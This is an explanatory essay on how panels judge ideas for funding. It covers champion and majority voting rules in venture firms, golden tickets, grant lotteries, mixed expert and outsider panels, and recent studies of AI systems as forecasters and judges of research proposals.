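A panel of five judges like the strict one described earlier, who endorses 40% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones, considers 1,000 ideas, 10 of them good. If the judges make mistakes independently, the chance that at least one endorses a given good idea is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table.

| Votes needed, of five | Good ideas funded (of 10) | Bad ideas funded (of 990) |
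|---|---|---|
| 1 (a champion) | 9.2 | 49 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 1 |
| 3 (a majority) | 3.2 | Almost none |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.1 | None |

Requiring two votes looks best for most purposes. If only one vote is required, 2.6 more good ideas are accepted, but so are about 48 more bad ones, so the change is worthwhile only if the benefit of a good idea is more than about 18 times the harm of a bad one. Venture capitalists can hope for that because a few investments bring in most of their returns, but most hospitals and government departments can't.

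These panels do so well because their members make different mistakes. If all five judges had learned the same things and always agreed, they would fund 4 good ideas and 10 bad ones under every rule in the table, as one judge would alone.

Large venture firms let a champion, a single partner who backs an investment, decide mainly when the company is young. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American venture firms and got answers from 35. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless someone used a veto. Only 20% used a champion rule at the next stage, and even fewer did for mature companies. The same firms changed their rule from stage to stage, so the pattern is not only due to differences between firms.

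Malenko and colleagues explain this with a model in which each partner can judge only some of the things that make a company valuable, such as its team, product or market. In a simplified version, each of five features is usually worth 1 but has a 1% chance of being worth 100, and each partner sees a different one. About 98% of the companies worth more than 100 will have exactly one exceptional feature. One partner will be thrilled and four unimpressed, so a majority vote would reject almost all of the best companies. If the features' values followed a bell curve instead, an outstanding company would usually be good at most things, and a majority would notice.

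In a numerical example in the paper, a firm with five partners makes 25 investments. Its chance of at least one tenfold return is 55.7% under a champion rule, 20.2% under a majority rule and 15% if everyone must agree. These figures come from the model's assumptions, so they show only how much the rule could matter. The model also assumes that partners want roughly the same thing. If they push pet projects, the losses from bad investments can exceed the gains from outliers. The later version, *Catching outliers*, adds that the firms say they use the champion rule to catch outliers.

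Records from a real firm support the model only in part. For *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (2025), Fitzgerald and Ray obtained every application to a large American start-up programme over three years, with more than 18,500 scores for over 7,000 companies. They calculated how the firm would have done under different decision rules. Requiring some consensus would have picked better companies on average. Letting one champion decide would have given much more variable results and may have been better at finding the rare big successes. This last finding is tentative because three years of applicants to one programme will include few such companies.

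Fitzgerald and Ray also traced some of the champions' enthusiasm to what they had in common with founders. Judges who shared a founder's sex, ethnicity or schooling gave the same company scores 8–11% higher in the first round than other judges did, and their scores predicted its performance less well. The bias was mostly among judges working alone. When the same people interviewed founders together, they asked more about the business and chose better companies. A 10 from a single judge may therefore reflect a shared background, such as having gone to the same university as the founder.

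### Golden tickets and lotteries

Some research funders give reviewers golden tickets, which let each reviewer choose only one proposal per funding round for direct support, whatever the others think. Feliciani describes the practice in *Wildcard in the review panel*. It makes sense for a reviewer to save the ticket for a promising proposal that colleagues are likely to reject.

The Villum Foundation in Denmark has run such a scheme, the Villum Experiment, since 2017. Three reviewers rate each proposal independently, without knowing who wrote it. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, each of the panel's 21 members can also cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that gets one. It does this because, according to its *Villum Experiment 2025*, panels seeking consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that look unripe or naive at first.

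Anonymity and rationing address two weaknesses of the champion rule in venture firms: hiding applicants' names makes it harder to favour a friend, and a reviewer with only one ticket can't back every appealing long shot. But most tickets will probably still go to ideas that fail. If 1% of proposals are good and each reviewer reads 60, only about 45% of reviewers will see a good one, so more than half the tickets would be wasted even if every reviewer judged perfectly.

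The project page *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes how researchers at CFA, a centre at Aarhus University, set out to study the scheme, including its blind review and golden ticket. Thomas Bjørnholm of the Villum Foundation warned that it would take some years to learn whether the programme brings in new ideas. It may take many years, because each round has at most 21 tickets. Until then, the case for golden tickets rests mainly on the reasoning behind champion rules.

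In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest, which gives judges less power. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants this way since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots between proposals that its panels can't rank against each other. Partial lotteries fit the evidence that reviewers are better at removing weak work than at ranking what remains.

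Suppose that 100 proposals pass the first review, 10 of them unconventional, and there is money for 20. If a slight preference for familiar work leaves only one unconventional proposal in the top 20, choosing the 20 by lottery would raise the number to two on average. But the lottery would be as likely to fund a bad unconventional proposal as a good one. It also can't help an idea that reviewers have already rejected as weak, and many American geologists of the 1920s would have rejected continental drift at that stage.

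Lotteries also let researchers measure how much grants help. Only chance separates the winners from the losers, so any later difference between the two groups comes from the grants. A funder can then avoid crediting its panel with successes that the money produced.

### Panels that mix near and distant reviewers

Outsiders can submit ideas or help judge them, and each role has its own drawbacks. A competition open to outsiders attracts more good ideas but usually many more bad ones. Suppose insiders submitted the 1,000 ideas in the earlier example and outsiders now submit 1,000 more, of which only two are good. From the outsiders' ideas, the strict judge would endorse an average of 0.8 good ones and 10 bad ones. Accepting ideas from outsiders would then be worthwhile only if the gain from a good idea were more than about 12 times the loss from a bad one. On InnoCentive, companies avoided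 most of these losses because their scientists could specify in advance what a solution had to do.

An outsider can improve a panel without being a better judge than the experts, as long as the outsider makes different mistakes. Suppose each expert's score misses an idea's true quality by an error with a variance of 1, and that two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.6 because they learned the same things. The average of their scores has an error variance of

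(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.8

If an outsider with an error variance of 1.44 replaces one of the experts, and the outsider's mistakes are unrelated to the remaining expert's, the panel's error variance falls to (1 + 1.44) / 4 = 0.61. If the outsider's error variance were above 2.2, the mixed panel would do worse than two experts. The case for mixed panels is therefore weakest for highly technical claims, where an outsider may be little better than chance.

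In a 2017 paper, Paola Criscuolo and colleagues studied panels that funded research projects inside a professional services firm. The panels were most generous to moderately novel projects and less so to very novel ones. Panels with more varied expertise favoured novelty more, and busy panels favoured it less. The finding on expertise is encouraging for mixed panels, but a panel can fund more novel projects just by lowering its standards.

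A distant reviewer may also mistake an old idea for a new one. *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* points out that an idea can be widely known in an organisation and still be unfamiliar to one employee. A mixed panel therefore needs close experts to identify which ideas are original, even if they don't decide which are worthwhile.

Mixing reviewers does little good if they see each other's scores and converge. In their 2022 experiments with 369 evaluators, Jacqueline Lane and colleagues also found that critical scores sway people more than favourable ones. Suppose five judges score a divisive proposal 10, 9, 3, 3 and 3. Each then sees the average of the other four scores and moves halfway towards it if it is lower than their own, or a quarter of the way if it is higher. The 10 becomes 7.3, the 9 becomes 6.9 and each 3 becomes 3.8, so no judge strongly supports the proposal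 any more. Its mean drops from 5.6 to 5.1, while a proposal that all five judges scored 6 stays at 6.

Carson and colleagues, by contrast, found that scientists gave negative reviews little extra weight when choosing between projects. The two results could both hold if people are more cautious when revising their own scores in front of colleagues than when reading a finished set of reviews. Discussion also has benefits, as the start-up programme's group interviews showed. A panel could try to keep judgements independent and still benefit from discussion by collecting independent scores first, letting members cast any decisive votes based on those scores, and only then meeting to discuss the remaining proposals. A funder would have to test this order.

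### AI systems as judges

An AI system doesn't fit any of the four kinds of outsider. It has been trained on more of the literature than any specialist could read, but it has no career in the field or reputation to protect. It is also cheap enough to consult about every proposal.

AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on standard forecasting questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025 they won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

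De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus tournament. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of these systems, cautions that open tournaments are not strict head-to-head tests.

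The Metaculus results also show that adding judges can make an average worse. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while the ten best bots nearly tied. Extra judges, including extra reviewers on a grant panel, help only if they know something.

AI forecasters can make the same mistakes as human ones. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. An AI judge that repeats the experts' mistakes adds less to a panel than one would expect from its accuracy. Alexander also reports that about a year ago AI systems did markedly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the crime rate. Funding decisions are also conditional, because a panel has to guess what would happen if it funded the work.

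When AI systems judge research proposals directly, they agree with experts only somewhat more often than they would by chance. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, recorded which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of these preferences, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing. The test treats the experts as correct, so a model would lose marks for disagreeing with them even when its judgement was better. Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly and mostly agreed, which leaves out the divisive proposals that a funder most needs help with.

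Experts' opinions of a proposal can also change a lot once someone carries it out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each, and had an AI system write ideas on the same topics. They used another model to even out the writing style. Without being told which ideas were the AI's, 79 expert reviewers rated those ideas as more novel.

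The same group then recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) reports that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, and their lead disappeared. Before the work, reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), though the gap between these two later scores could be due to chance.

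The AI ideas came from a model released in mid-2024, so the result is a poor guide to what AI can produce now, but it is more useful as evidence about reviewers. The experts were too impressed by ideas that sounded new, whereas critics of peer review usually accuse experts of undervaluing novelty.

Two studies from October 2026 judged AI systems by the results of the experiments they chose. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research. Each researcher, human or AI, designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer did all the coding. The best expert attempt on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

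The models in TasteVal had good conditions for developing sound judgement, because they were judging which experiment to try next and got quick, clear feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test whether models can choose a problem worth solving. When they hid the scoring rule on four tasks, an earlier model's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts' submissions had no new components either, so the tasks, or the 40-hour limit on computing time, explain this result better than a difference between people and machines does.

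In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) let the AI models choose their own questions. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed five small experiments at a time and ranked them. A separate AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results. A model's first choice matched the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the models tended to favour whichever experiment they had written first. Always choosing that experiment would have done about as well, and the difference of 3 percentage points was well within the range of chance.

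The models also leaned towards safe choices. Their top-ranked experiments came out as predicted 47% of the time and their bottom-ranked ones 29%. When given only the paper and the list of proposals, the models ranked an original, non-obvious experiment first less often than random choice would have. The auditors, which were also AI systems, preferred obvious experiments too, so a bold choice may have scored badly even if a human expert would have admired it. Kanke found that models agreed more with models from the same company than with those from competitors. A funder that wants independent opinions from AI should therefore use models from more than one company.
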